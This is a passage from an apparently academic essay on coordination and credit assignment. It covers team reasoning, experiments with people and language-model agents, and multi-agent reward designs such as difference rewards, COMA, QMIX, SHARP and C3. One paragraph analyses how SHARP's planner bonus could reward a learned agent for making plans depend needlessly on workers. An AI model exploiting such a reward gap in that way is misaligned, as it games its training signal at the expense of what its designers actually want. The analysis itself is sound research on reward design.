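The results discussed so far, such as relief from thirst, are separate from the acts that produce them, but some goods consist in the acts themselves. The philosopher John Searle imagines people scattered around a park who all run to a shelter when it starts to rain, and then dancers who make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. If G is the number of people who stay dry, each runner adds one to it. A dancer doesn't add a quantity of performance in this way, just as a violist doesn't add a quarter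 of a string quartet's performance.

An agent can still ask what would be lost if it stayed away. But if G measures a performance, an agent can't calculate it from a list of everyone's movements alone. The description of each action also has to include how it is connected to the others. In the park, the two groups make the same movements, but only one of them performs a dance. Butterfill and Sinigaglia give a similar example, in which members of a flash mob noisily open their newspapers on a signal to start a performance. A bystander who happens to open hers at the same moment makes as much noise as any of them but isn't performing.

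In Margaret Gilbert's example, Jack and Sue are taking a walk together. If Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up, she is entitled to complain, even if they both still reach their destination.

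## Whether the choices of others move with one's own

An agent that judges its act by the difference that act makes holds the others' acts fixed. A universalising agent supposes that the others will do whatever it does, and a team reasoner treats everyone's acts as parts of one choice. Gold (2014) writes in *Team reasoning and cooperation* that, for a team reasoner, each member's act is rational because the joint action is rational for the team. These assumptions can lead to different acts given the same facts, so it matters how the others' choices are related to the agent's own.

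Let P(x | a) be the probability that the others do x, given that the agent does a. The expected value of G if the agent does a is then

Σ P(x | a) × G(a, x),

summed over every possible x. The difference view uses the same P(x) for every act. Universalising gives probability 1 to the case in which everyone else also does a. In Regan's example, G is 10 if Whiff and Poof both push their buttons, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. Suppose Whiff thinks that Poof is 30% likely to push. If that chance is the same whatever Whiff does, pushing has an expected G of 3 and not pushing has 4.2, so he shouldn't push. If Poof is certain to match him, he should push. A team reasoner starts from the plan in which both push, and then needs to know how likely Poof is to be reasoning as a member of the team.

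The others' choices can be correlated with the agent's choice without being caused by it. Two people who learned to drive in France will probably both keep right on an unmarked track, although neither influences the other. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should use P(x | a) even in such cases. Many decision theorists reject the theory because they think an agent should consider only what its act would cause.

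### One's own choice as evidence

The psychologist Joachim Krueger and his colleagues think that people expect members of their own group to act as they themselves do. This is social projection theory. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, set out the argument for it, which goes back to Robyn Dawes. Imagine an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls, in which every proportion of red is equally likely. The chance of drawing a red ball is 1/2. If the first ball is red and goes back into the urn, the chance that the next is also red rises to

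∫θ² dθ / ∫θ dθ = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3,

where θ is the proportion of red balls and both integrals run from 0 to 1. A person's own choice is like the first ball, since it is one piece of evidence about how people choose.

In the three-agent example, an agent that knows nothing about the others can apply the same reasoning. If it ignores its own choice, it considers it equally likely that zero, one or two of the others will contribute, so the expected G is 4/3 if it contributes and 2/3 if it stays out. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the expected G is 2 if it contributes and 0 if it stays out. Universalising happens to give the same values, although here the agent isn't certain that the others will match it.

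Colman and colleagues have two main objections. People nearly always know something about how others behave, so one more example should hardly change their expectations. They also can't learn from a choice until they have made it, so what they learn can't explain why they made it. Krueger answers that people imagine each choice and ask what it would imply about what others will do. Colman and colleagues reply that an option someone has merely thought about is no evidence of what anyone will do. But an agent can work out P(x | a) before doing a, just as someone can work out what a red ball would show before drawing one. The objection about prior knowledge is more serious, because it means the effect is usually small. In *Multi-Heuristic Strategy Choice*, their reply to Krueger, Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2013) maintain that social projection can't adequately explain coordination.

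### What people do in coordination games

More than 96% of people choose High in Hi-Lo, and several theories can explain why. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a level-0 player picks at random, and each higher-level player makes the best reply to a mixture of the levels below. A level-1 player therefore assumes the other player is equally likely to make either choice, which favours High, and players at higher levels also choose High. Colman and colleagues instead propose strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which each player chooses as if the other could foresee the choice and would make the best reply. Team reasoning and social projection also lead to High, so Hi-Lo can't distinguish between these theories.

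Step-by-step guessing does fail in the Stag Hunt. In Colman and colleagues' version, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both chase hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A level-1 player expects 4.5 from the stag and 7.5 from the hare, so chooses the hare, as do players at every higher level. Yet in an earlier experiment by Colman and Stirk, 79% of players chose the stag.

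To separate the theories further, Colman and colleagues designed 12 games with three or four options, in which the two players usually got different payoffs. They had 68 students and employees of the University of Leicester play each game once, without feedback, and paid them according to one game picked at random. In the first game, a player who guesses that the other will choose at random should pick B, one who looks for the highest joint total should pick C, and one who expects the other to make the best reply to their choice should pick A. B was picked by 28 players, A by 25 and C by 15.

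In the games with four options, each theory predicted a different choice. Level-1 guessing fitted 46% of choices, team reasoning 27%, strong Stackelberg reasoning 18% and level-2 guessing 9%. Random choice would have given each theory 25%, so these games give very little evidence of team reasoning. In the games with three options, after adjusting for overlapping predictions, the shares were 37% for level-1 guessing, 31% for strong Stackelberg reasoning, 20% for team reasoning and 11% for level-2 guessing. A second experiment with 59 new players gave nearly the same results.

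This is weak evidence about agents who share an objective, because the instructions told the players to maximise their own points. The games may also have been too hard. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, suspect that large payoff tables overtaxed people, who used simple rules instead. The players' own accounts fit this suspicion, as their most common reason was avoiding the worst payoff. Some differences between people's methods remain in simpler games, however. In two experiments with symmetric three-option games, Pulford and Colman (2014) found that people tended to choose as if expecting a best reply, but did so less when this led to small payoffs.

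*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) uses games in which both players always get the same payoff. In a typical game with five options, matching on any of the first four pays each player 10, matching on the fifth pays each 9, and failing to match pays nothing. A level-1 player, who assumes the other picks at random, expects 10/5 = 2 from each of the first four options and 9/5 = 1.8 from the fifth, and so avoids the fifth. Two team reasoners with no way to choose among the first four would match on one of them only a quarter of the time, for an average of 2.5, so they should both pick the fifth and get 9. Parfit's rescue, in which the option that saves nine people stands out from two that save ten, has the same structure.

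In Amsterdam, large majorities chose the fifth option. In Nottingham, people chose all five about equally often, which gives an average of only about 2. Faillo and colleagues note that the Nottingham choices in these games fit neither theory. The sessions also included games in which every option paid the same and the options differed only in their labels. These labels were different in the two cities, and in Amsterdam the best way to match was to pick the odd one out. Bardsley and colleagues suggest that this habit carried over and helped people notice that the fifth option was the only one of its kind. If so, whether two people find the best plan can depend on which games they played shortly before.

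Faillo and colleagues then tested when people reason in this way. Their players saw three circles, each showing a payoff for each player, and got those payoffs only if both clicked the same circle. Two of the circles were mirror images, such as 10 for one player and 9 for the other, and the reverse. Team reasoning predicted that players would choose the third circle, as the team's best choice, in all 18 games. Level-k theory, a close relative of cognitive hierarchy theory, predicted other choices in nine of them. Neither theory predicted behaviour well in every game. People were more likely to choose the third circle when its payoffs were more equal than those of the other circles, and less likely when each of the other circles, taken alone, was better for both players.

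Earlier experiments by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich also found that unequal payoffs interfere with coordination. Students in Chicago usually matched when choosing between the Sears Tower and the less famous AT&T Building for equal payoffs. Once each building paid a different player slightly more, they did no better than chance. Agents who share G can't have this conflict, but they can still overlook the best plan when it looks worse than the alternatives, as 9 does beside 10.

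### What the choices cannot distinguish

The same choice can come from different expectations or different motives. When Whiff pushes his button, he may think Poof will probably push too, or he may universalise without expecting Poof to follow. Both kinds of reasoning gave Whiff the same threshold for pushing, so an experimenter who sees only Whiff's choices can't tell which kind he is using.

To find out, the experimenter can ask Whiff what he expects Poof to do, or tell him what Poof will do. Suppose Whiff learns that Poof has already decided not to push. If he only wants G to be high, he won't push either, whereas someone who universalises strongly will still push. The same test separates universalising from altruism, since an altruist cares about what actually happens to Poof, not about what would have happened if Poof had acted likewise. Grillo cites an experiment by van Leeuwen and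 Alger (2024) as evidence of Kantian motives in people. Such evidence would show that some people give weight to universalising, but not that others will act as they do.

People also combine methods: in Colman and colleagues' first experiment, 79% of players reported using two or more kinds of reasoning in a single game. Someone might look for the best joint plan, doubt that the other player will do the same, and then choose an option that avoids a payoff of zero. Written messages give more information than choices do. Faillo and colleagues cite a study in which players sent each other recommendations, and very few mentioned how hard it would be to match on one of two identical options. This may be why people overlook the option that pays 9.

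### Nine agents and eight jobs

When AI agents run the same model on the same input, their choices can move together very closely. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested how this affects a group. Sixteen language-model agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. Each round, an agent could send its job to server A, send it to server B or wait. B could finish two jobs per round. A was down for the first two rounds and could then finish six per round, but the status report was two rounds late, so it still listed A as down after A had recovered.

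The agents first had to discover that A had recovered. In one test, the researchers sent all the agents to B for two rounds and then let the remaining 12 choose freely. When they weren't told that A might recover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried A in 1,152 decisions. After reading a 69-word description of how A could recover, 99% of the Haiku agents tried A with one layout of the status report, but only 1% did with another.

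In the main test, the researchers gave the agents the discovery. Nine jobs were left with one round to go, and every agent saw a correct record that A had just served a request. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

The group can complete eight jobs, for example by sending seven agents to A and two to B. If all nine go to A, it completes six. If each agent independently chooses A with the same probability p, the expected number of completed jobs peaks at 7.40, when p is about 0.74. Even then, the group completes all eight only about 54% of the time, because too many or too few agents often choose A.

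Ezaki and colleagues tested five models, with 24 groups per model, and none reached 7.40 completed jobs. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all of their requests to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent 147 of its 216 requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88.

Selfishness doesn't explain the failure, although each agent had instructions to finish its own job and none had a group objective. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of finishing its job at A, but is certain to finish at B and would raise the group's total by one by going there. An agent that predicted the others correctly would have chosen B whether it cared about its own job or the total. If all nine agents were purely selfish and fully informed, and all used the same probability, they would settle on choosing A with probability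 p = 0.81 and complete 7.29 jobs on average. A shared objective could raise this by only 0.11, to 7.40, while assigned roles could raise it by 0.71, to 8.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers equally often, so they differed only in how the numbers were grouped. The table gives the average number of jobs completed.

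| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol chose A about equally often in both conditions, in 160 of 216 decisions when group members had the same number and in 158 when they had different ones. It had apparently adopted a threshold, since in an earlier test it never chose B with a number below 0.7 and chose B in two thirds of cases with a higher one. When everyone had the same number, the proportion of agents choosing A was nearly right on average but wrong in almost every group. In 17 of the 24 Sol groups, every member chose A. In the other seven, most members chose B, and those groups completed only two to four jobs.

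### Why reasoning alike hurts when roles must differ

Nine agents that apply the same deterministic rule to the same input can't split into seven and two, however well each reasons, just as the three identical agents in the threshold example can't split. An agent may notice that the others will all go to A and go to B instead, but if all nine notice this, they all go to B and complete only two jobs.

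A test without any failure shows the same problem over several rounds. A could finish six jobs per round throughout, and Luna's agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents first went to A. The ten that A turned away then went to B, and the eight still waiting went back to A. When the agents couldn't see these counts, most of those turned away tried A again, and the group finished sooner.

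Telling the agents about the competition didn't reliably help either. When Ezaki and colleagues told them that nine jobs were left, every Haiku agent still chose A, and Luna's average share of requests to A didn't change. Explicit rules worked better when they covered every agent. One rule told agents with a number below 0.22 to use B and the others to use A. Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. When the rule covered only the agents with low numbers, it helped Haiku but hurt Luna, because more than half of Luna's remaining agents also chose B.

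Even a rule that every agent follows can't guarantee eight completions if the agents' numbers are random, because too many or too few agents may have low numbers. Numbering the agents from 1 to 9 and sending the last two to B would guarantee eight. Crowding into A does no harm when A has room for everyone. Haiku and Luna lost nothing by crowding into A when only six jobs were left, or when they could retry in a second round.

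### What a symmetric optimum guarantees

A designer might instead have all the agents learn one set of probabilities together. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* proves what this achieves for agents that share G and have interchangeable roles. Suppose they all use the same probabilities, and no small change to these common probabilities would raise expected G. Then no agent can raise it alone, even by a large change. In the terms used here, a local optimum among symmetric plans is person-by-person optimal. The proof goes:

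1. Suppose one agent could raise G by switching to some action.
2. Have all the agents shift a tiny amount of probability to that action.
3. The chance that this changes exactly one agent's action is far greater than the chance that it changes several, if the shift is small enough.
4. A change by exactly one agent raises G on average, so the common shift does too. The original plan therefore wasn't a local optimum.

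In the three-agent example, expected G is 24p² − 16p³ − 6p if all three contribute with probability p. Its slope is

48p(1 − p) − 6 = 3 × [16p(1 − p) − 2],

and the expression in square brackets is one agent's expected own difference from contributing. So when the group can't gain by adjusting p, a single agent can't gain by changing its own action. Universalising and going by one's own difference then agree, because the common probability is already the best one nearby.

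The guarantee doesn't ensure a good plan. A p of 0 is also a local optimum, because the slope there is −6, yet it gives a G of 0. Learning that starts near 0 will stay there, while learning that starts above 0.146 will climb to 0.854.

A second theorem in the same work gives the condition under which a group needs different roles. Apart from certain special cases, a local optimum among symmetric plans is also a local optimum among all plans exactly when no agent randomises. So if the agents randomise, some of them can do better by changing together in different ways. For example, suppose all three agents contribute with probability 0.854. If one raises its probability to 1 and another lowers it to 0.707, expected G rises from 2.41 to 2.54, although neither change alone would have raised it. If they continue in opposite directions, they can reach the plan worth 4, in which two agents contribute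 and one stays out.

In another example, two taxis have two groups to serve. G is 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If each tosses a coin, G averages 1.5, and neither can raise that average alone. They can reach 2 only by taking different roles. By contrast, when ten robots do best by all choosing the same simple action a, even small joint changes make things worse.

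The researchers generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. When they drew the payoffs at random, the best symmetric plan involved randomising in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game. It never did in games built so that everyone does best to choose the same action. Once a designer has trained one shared policy to a local optimum, retraining a single agent therefore can't improve it, but retraining two may.

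### Groups of people and groups of language models

People sometimes take on different roles without being assigned them. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares people with language models in a game where each player picks a number and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players can't talk or see each other's numbers. After each round, they learn whether the sum was too high or too low, and in half the games also by how much. The human results came from a 2011 experiment with 18 groups of 2 to 17 people, each group playing ten games of up to 15 rounds. Maini and colleagues ran groups of the same sizes with versions of DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all older models.

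When players learned the size of the error, groups of two or three people needed 4.3 rounds on average, and the best models needed 5.0. In groups of ten or more, people needed 11.1 rounds and the best models 11.6. Some models did far worse, and many of their larger groups almost never found the target. People also improved from game to game, while most of the models didn't.

The main difficulty is deciding how much of the error to correct. If three players are 30 short and each adds 30, the group ends up 60 too high. The power station engineers who each responded as if they were alone made the same mistake. Groups of people corrected an average of about 77% of the error each round, so they fell a little short and moved steadily closer. Groups of models corrected about 139%, so they overshot.

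People also changed their numbers less as they approached the target, and some never changed them at all, which left the others with fewer changing numbers to adjust to. In games where players learned the size of the error, 4% of people in small groups kept one number throughout, compared with 12% in medium groups and 19% in large ones. No language model kept one number throughout in any condition. Mixing different models in one group didn't produce useful roles either, as the medium and large mixed groups averaged the full 15 rounds when they learned the size of the error. Maini and colleagues later successfully trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its number more often, but the players would still need to settle who keeps their number and who adjusts.

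### Finding out for a particular group

An agent can know how often others choose each act without knowing how their choices are related to its own. Suppose Whiff has records of many pairs who faced the same two buttons, and 30% of the people in them pushed. If partners pushed 30% of the time whatever the other person did, he shouldn't push. But suppose 80% of those who pushed had a partner who pushed. Then only about 9% of those who didn't push had a partner who pushed. According to evidential decision theory, pushing has an expected G of 8 and not pushing about 5.5, so Whiff should push.

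These records could still mislead him if the pairs were responding to something they could all see. For example, everyone might push when a green light is on and nobody when it is off. Partners would then always match, but if Whiff can see that the light is off, he has no reason to expect Poof to push just because he does. He needs records of people who had the information he has now. If nobody has ever pushed with the light off, the records don't show what Poof would do if Whiff pushed, and only an experiment could.

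Such experiments are easy to run with AI agents because a tester can give many copies the same prompt. Ezaki and colleagues estimated how often agents chose each option in 11 groups and used this to predict how many jobs a twelfth group would complete, assuming that its members chose independently. In the conditions where choices varied, the predicted averages were off by only 0.056 jobs. So the agents matched because each independently had the same strong tendency towards A. An agent that already knew this tendency would learn nothing more about the others from its own choice, and should choose B based on the difference its own choice makes. A designer who rewrites the prompt for all nine changes all their tendencies at once, and should choose the prompt that would be best for all of them to follow.

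A tester can find out whether a group can divide up a task by giving its members distinct labels and comparing the results with those of a group whose members share one label. To find out whether members will do their parts in a joint plan, the tester can use a game like the one with four tens and a nine, in which people who guess step by step choose differently from people who reason as a team. Asking members beforehand what they expect of one another helps to separate their beliefs from their motives. The tester would also have to repeat these tests, because results can vary from one date to another. With the same prompt and no record of A's success, Luna's share of requests to A ranged from 27% to 52% on different dates in October 2026.

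## What a learner should be rewarded for

Most of the agents discussed so far could work out G for any joint plan they considered, but an agent that learns by trial and error usually can't. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. It has to discover its own contribution from these numbers. If a hundred agents learn at once and each receives G as its reward, each has the right objective. But G can be a poor signal for an agent to learn from, because it varies mostly with what the other ninety-nine do.

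Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, treated this as a design problem for systems too large for one controller to run, such as groups of satellites or data networks. The designer knows G and must choose each learner's reward so that G is high when the learners pursue their own rewards. They point out that this designer has more freedom than a lawmaker, who can only add incentives to what people already want. The designer chooses the rewards outright, and doesn't need auctions or similar devices to get honest reports.

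### Alignment and learnability

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, set two requirements for a learner's reward. It should be aligned with G, which means that whenever the learner changes its own action and the others keep theirs, its reward rises if G rises and falls if G falls. (They call such rewards "factored".) It should also be learnable, which means that it depends mainly on the learner's own action. In simplified form, they measure this as

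learnability = |gap between the average rewards of two actions| / √(variance of the reward when the action stays the same).

The team reward, which gives every learner G itself, is perfectly aligned, but its learnability falls as the team grows. A fixed reward for each contribution would be very easy to learn from, but it isn't aligned. In the three-agent example, all three agents would learn to contribute, which gives a G of 2 when 4 was possible.

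The loss of learnability can be large. Suppose 100 learners each add an independent random amount with variance 1 to G, and one learner has an action that raises G by 0.5 on average compared with its alternative. The team reward has a variance of 100. If the learner tries each action n times, the gap between the two average rewards has a standard error of √(200/n). For the true gap of 0.5 to equal two standard errors, it needs

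√(200/n) = 0.25, so n = 3,200 trials of each action.

An ideal difference reward would remove the other learners' noise and leave only this learner's own, which has variance 1. The standard error would then be √(2/n), and 32 trials of each action would be enough. With N such learners, the team reward takes 32N trials per action, while the ideal difference reward takes 32 for any N.

### Subtracting what the learner can't change

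A difference reward subtracts from G some quantity h that depends only on what the other agents do. If the others do x and the learner switches from action b to action c, its reward changes by

[G(c, x) − h(x)] − [G(b, x) − h(x)] = G(c, x) − G(b, x).

The subtracted quantity cancels, so the reward ranks the learner's actions exactly as G does. This is true for any h, so the designer can choose the one that removes the most noise.

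Tumer and Wolpert describe two difference rewards. The Wonderful Life Utility subtracts from G the value G would have had if the learner had taken some fixed action, such as doing nothing. The Aristocrat Utility subtracts the average value of G over all the actions the learner might have taken. Tumer and Wolpert show that, under mild approximations, the Aristocrat Utility is the most learnable difference reward.

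The table gives all three rewards in the three-agent example. Each cell shows the reward for contributing, then the reward for staying out. The fixed action is staying out, and the Aristocrat column assumes the learner is equally likely to do either.

| Other agents who contribute | Team reward | Wonderful Life | Aristocrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | -2, 0 | -2, 0 | -1, 1 |
| One | 4, -2 | 6, 0 | 3, -3 |
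| Both | 2, 4 | -2, 0 | -1, 1 |

If nobody else contributes, contributing earns 2 less than staying out in every column, so the plan in which nobody contributes is just as stable under a difference reward as under the team reward. Three learners that each start out contributing 10% of the time will gradually stop contributing under any of these rewards, and a less noisy reward may only make them stop sooner.

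A difference reward can also be noisier than the team reward. If each of the others contributes half the time, contributing is better by 2 on average. For this gap to reach two standard errors, a learner must try each action 12 times with the team reward, 16 times with Wonderful Life and 8 times with Aristocrat. Wonderful Life does worse than the team reward here because the value it subtracts doesn't rise and fall closely enough with G. In a large team, where the others cause most of the variation, it usually does much better.

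Tumer and Wolpert tested these rewards on a problem with 100 faulty measuring devices. Each device has a fixed error, and the task is to choose a set whose errors average as close to zero as possible. One learner per device decides whether to include it. Over 1,000 runs of 200 steps, learners with the team reward had trouble learning and did worse than a simple search that kept the best set found so far. Learners with the Aristocrat Utility did best, and their advantage over the search grew to a factor of about twenty with 1,000 devices. Learners with the Wonderful Life reward did not make good use of the extra devices.

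Difference rewards suit this problem very well because G is a short formula. Once everyone has chosen, recalculating G with one choice changed takes almost no computation.

### Predicting the counterfactual

When G comes from a long game or a physical task, nobody can simply recalculate it. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method called COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, which predicts the missing values:

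1. During training, a central program called a critic sees the whole situation and everyone's actions, and learns to predict the G that will follow.
2. For each agent, the critic predicts G for the action the agent took and for every other action it could have taken, with the others' actions fixed.
3. COMA averages these predictions, weighting each action by the agent's current probability of choosing it.
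4. The agent becomes more likely to repeat its action if the prediction for that action is above the average, and less likely if it is below.

So an agent's credit for action ai is

Q(s, a) − Σ πi(b) × Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by b),

summed over every action b, where s is the situation, Q is the critic's prediction and πi(b) is the agent's probability of choosing b. This is the Aristocrat Utility with predictions in place of true values. It needs no extra runs, but the credit is only as good as the critic. After training, the agents act without it.

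### Splitting G into separate scores

Another family of methods has each agent learn a score for each of its own actions. In value-decomposition networks (VDN), which Peter Sunehag and colleagues proposed in 2017, training adjusts all the scores together so that the chosen actions' scores add up to a prediction of G. Each agent can then act alone by choosing its highest-scoring action. This works if the agents' highest-scoring actions together form the joint plan with the highest predicted G, which they always do when the prediction is a sum.

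QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced a year later, keeps this property without requiring the scores to be summed. It combines them with a mixing network whose predicted G never falls when one agent's score rises. How the network combines the scores can depend on the situation.

Neither method can represent the payoffs of the three-agent example. If an agent's score is higher for contributing than for staying out, monotone mixing implies that contributing is at least as good whatever the others do. But contributing raises G only when exactly one other agent contributes, and otherwise lowers it. A higher score for staying out fails too, because contributing is better in that one case.

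If the training data contain all eight joint plans equally often, the best-fitting sum predicts a G of -2, 0, 2 and 4 for zero, one, two and three contributors. For every agent, contributing scores 2 more than staying out, so all three contribute, and G is 2 instead of the predicted 4. The best-fitting monotone mixing predicts -1.5 for zero or one contributor and 3.5 for two or three, and it also leads all three to contribute.

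The 2 in the fitted sum is the difference each agent's contribution is expected to make to G when the others contribute half the time. If the data came from agents that contributed 10% of the time, the figure would be -0.56 and nobody would contribute. The scores that G is split into therefore depend on the others' past behaviour, just as a difference reward does.

If two agents' scores favoured contributing and the third's favoured staying out, the agents would choose the best plan, even though no monotone mixing of those scores could predict every payoff correctly. A later version, Weighted QMIX, therefore gives more weight to accurately predicting the payoffs of the better joint plans.

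### Removing an agent and running the task again

In a team of language models, an action is usually a whole message, and the reward may depend only on whether the final answer is correct. A designer can't list every message a model might have written, and the models rarely write the same one twice. Some recent methods therefore rerun the task without one of the agents.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of models on mathematics problems. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Solver also attempts the problem alone, and the Thinker's credit is the pair's result minus the result of that attempt. If both answers are correct, the Thinker gets no credit, whereas the team reward would have encouraged it to repeat a message that may have made no difference.

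The table compares this reward with a shared one. Both versions used GRPO, a training method that samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above their average. MATH500 and AMC23 are sets of math problems, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, counterfactual | AMC23, shared | AMC23, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
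| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

All four models improved on MATH500, but only by 1 to 2.2 points, and each figure comes from a single training run. AMC23 has 40 problems, so a 10-point gain means four more correct answers. When trained with a different optimiser, OLMo 3 7B scored 87.0 on MATH500 using the shared reward and 84.4 using the counterfactual one.

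These small gains may not come from reducing noise. Suppose the pair solves a problem 70% of the time and the Solver alone solves it 50% of the time. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the team reward has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The Solver's separate attempt has a variance of 0.25 and is independent of the pair's, so the difference between them has a variance of 0.46. An ideal difference reward holds the other agents' randomness fixed, but running the Solver again samples it anew.

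Subtracting the result of the separate attempt could still help by adjusting for each problem's difficulty, but GRPO already does this by comparing attempts at the same problem. Li and colleagues prove that their subtraction leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, and that it reduces noise if it is closer to the ideal correction than subtracting nothing. But GRPO already subtracts something, so the comparison with subtracting nothing doesn't apply to it. Some of the gain may instead come from a change to the Solver's reward, which now combines the pair's result with that of the Solver's separate attempt.

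*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies a similar method, SHARP, to larger teams. A planner divides a question into subtasks and hands them to workers that can search the web or run code. A single model, Qwen3 8B, plays every role. Each worker's reward is

A worker's reward is 0.9 times the team's result, plus 0.9 times the difference between that result and the team's result without the worker, plus 0.1 times the share of the worker's tool calls that were valid.

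SHARP stands for "Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy", but the middle term of its reward is an own difference rather than a Shapley value, because it compares the full team with only one smaller group.

SHARP scored 50.76 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, while MATPO, a similar team trained only on the shared result, scored 47.00. Across four sets of questions, SHARP averaged 32.56 and MATPO averaged 30.81. Giving this credit only to the planner raised the MuSiQue score to 47.60, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.00, so most of the gain appeared only when both received it. The trained team also used fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), about 8,300 per question compared with 9,100.

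Unlike the workers' credit, the planner's isn't aligned with G. The planner receives a bonus based on the average of its workers' positive credits. Suppose it can get a question right either by working out the answer and asking a worker only to check it, or by relying on the worker completely. The team's result is the same, but the planner earns the bonus only in the second case, because only then would the team have failed without the worker. So it has an incentive to make its plans depend on workers even when they don't need to. The fall in token use suggests that it didn't learn to do this by adding unnecessary steps, but it could also do it without adding any.

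After training, removing a worker would have made the result worse in about 13% of cases and better in about 4%. In the other 83%, it would have made no difference, so the worker received no credit or blame from most of the extra runs.

### Replacing one message

Removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not the value of a particular message. It also gives the remaining agents an input they would never normally see. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that this shifts the credit of every message the agent might have written at that point by the same amount. The shift doesn't affect which message looks best, but it can distort comparisons between agents, and extra runs don't remove it.

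Their method, C3, replaces the message instead:

1. Stop a recorded run just before an agent writes a message.
2. Have the agent write several alternative messages, for example four.
3. For each alternative, let the rest of the team finish the task several times.
4. Compare each alternative's average result with the average for the others.

This keeps everything before the message fixed and averages over the randomness after it. With four alternatives and four continuations of each, the variance of a message's credit is one third that of a single result, however many agents there are.

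Chen and colleagues checked C3's credit against a separate, more careful estimate that used 16 continuations per message instead of four. C3's rankings of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same runs. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, only slightly higher than C3's 0.69.

Over five training runs, a two-agent team trained with C3 scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than one trained with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same credit. Training with C3 also used 37% fewer tokens than training with MAPPO, which uses a critic.

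C3 can do this only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, including web search results and anything the agents have stored in memory. Otherwise, restarting from the record may not restore the real situation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, shows that when something relevant is missing from the text, two systems can produce identical records even though the same action helps in one and does harm in the other.

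The gain of 8.28 points is much larger than the 1 to 2.2 points that Li and colleagues found on the same test, also with two-agent teams. Replacing a message may work better than removing an agent. But the shared-reward baselines also differed, so the gains don't show how the methods would compare in the same experiment.

### Rewarding each agent's share

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of dividing credit in one system. Three copies of GPT-5 acted as medical specialists and discussed patients with rare diseases for up to three rounds. The researchers gave each remark credit, turned the highest-scoring remarks from 30 cases into short written lessons, and gave these to the specialists for later cases. The models' weights never changed, so the study tested how to choose good examples rather than how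 to train a model.

The simplest method divided the team's result in proportion to scores from a judge model. The others used the difference each agent made or an estimate of its Shapley value. The table shows how often the final list ranked the correct disease first, in the top three or in the top ten.

| Credit | First | Top three | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
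| Own difference | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| No lessons (best other team) | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Own difference did slightly better than the judge's scores at the top of the list, but with 2,185 cases in the benchmark, each score has a standard error of about one point. The Shapley value did clearly worse, and a team given its lessons put the right disease first no more often than a team without lessons. Hu and colleagues found that it gave high scores to remarks that kept the discussion orderly, such as advice to combine colleagues' comments coherently. These remarks score well on average because they help almost any group a little, while the insight that settles a diagnosis may matter only in certain groups.

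*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes training language models on their Shapley values, with each agent's share divided further among its messages. The paper offers a theory without experiments. It argues that an agent earns almost nothing by duplicating another's work. This is true of own difference but not of the Shapley value, which gives two agents half the credit each when either could do the whole job alone.

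Shares also fail the alignment test, because the third agent in the threshold example increases its share by joining even though this lowers G. A learner rewarded with its share would therefore learn to join.

### Leaving out rewards that an act can't affect

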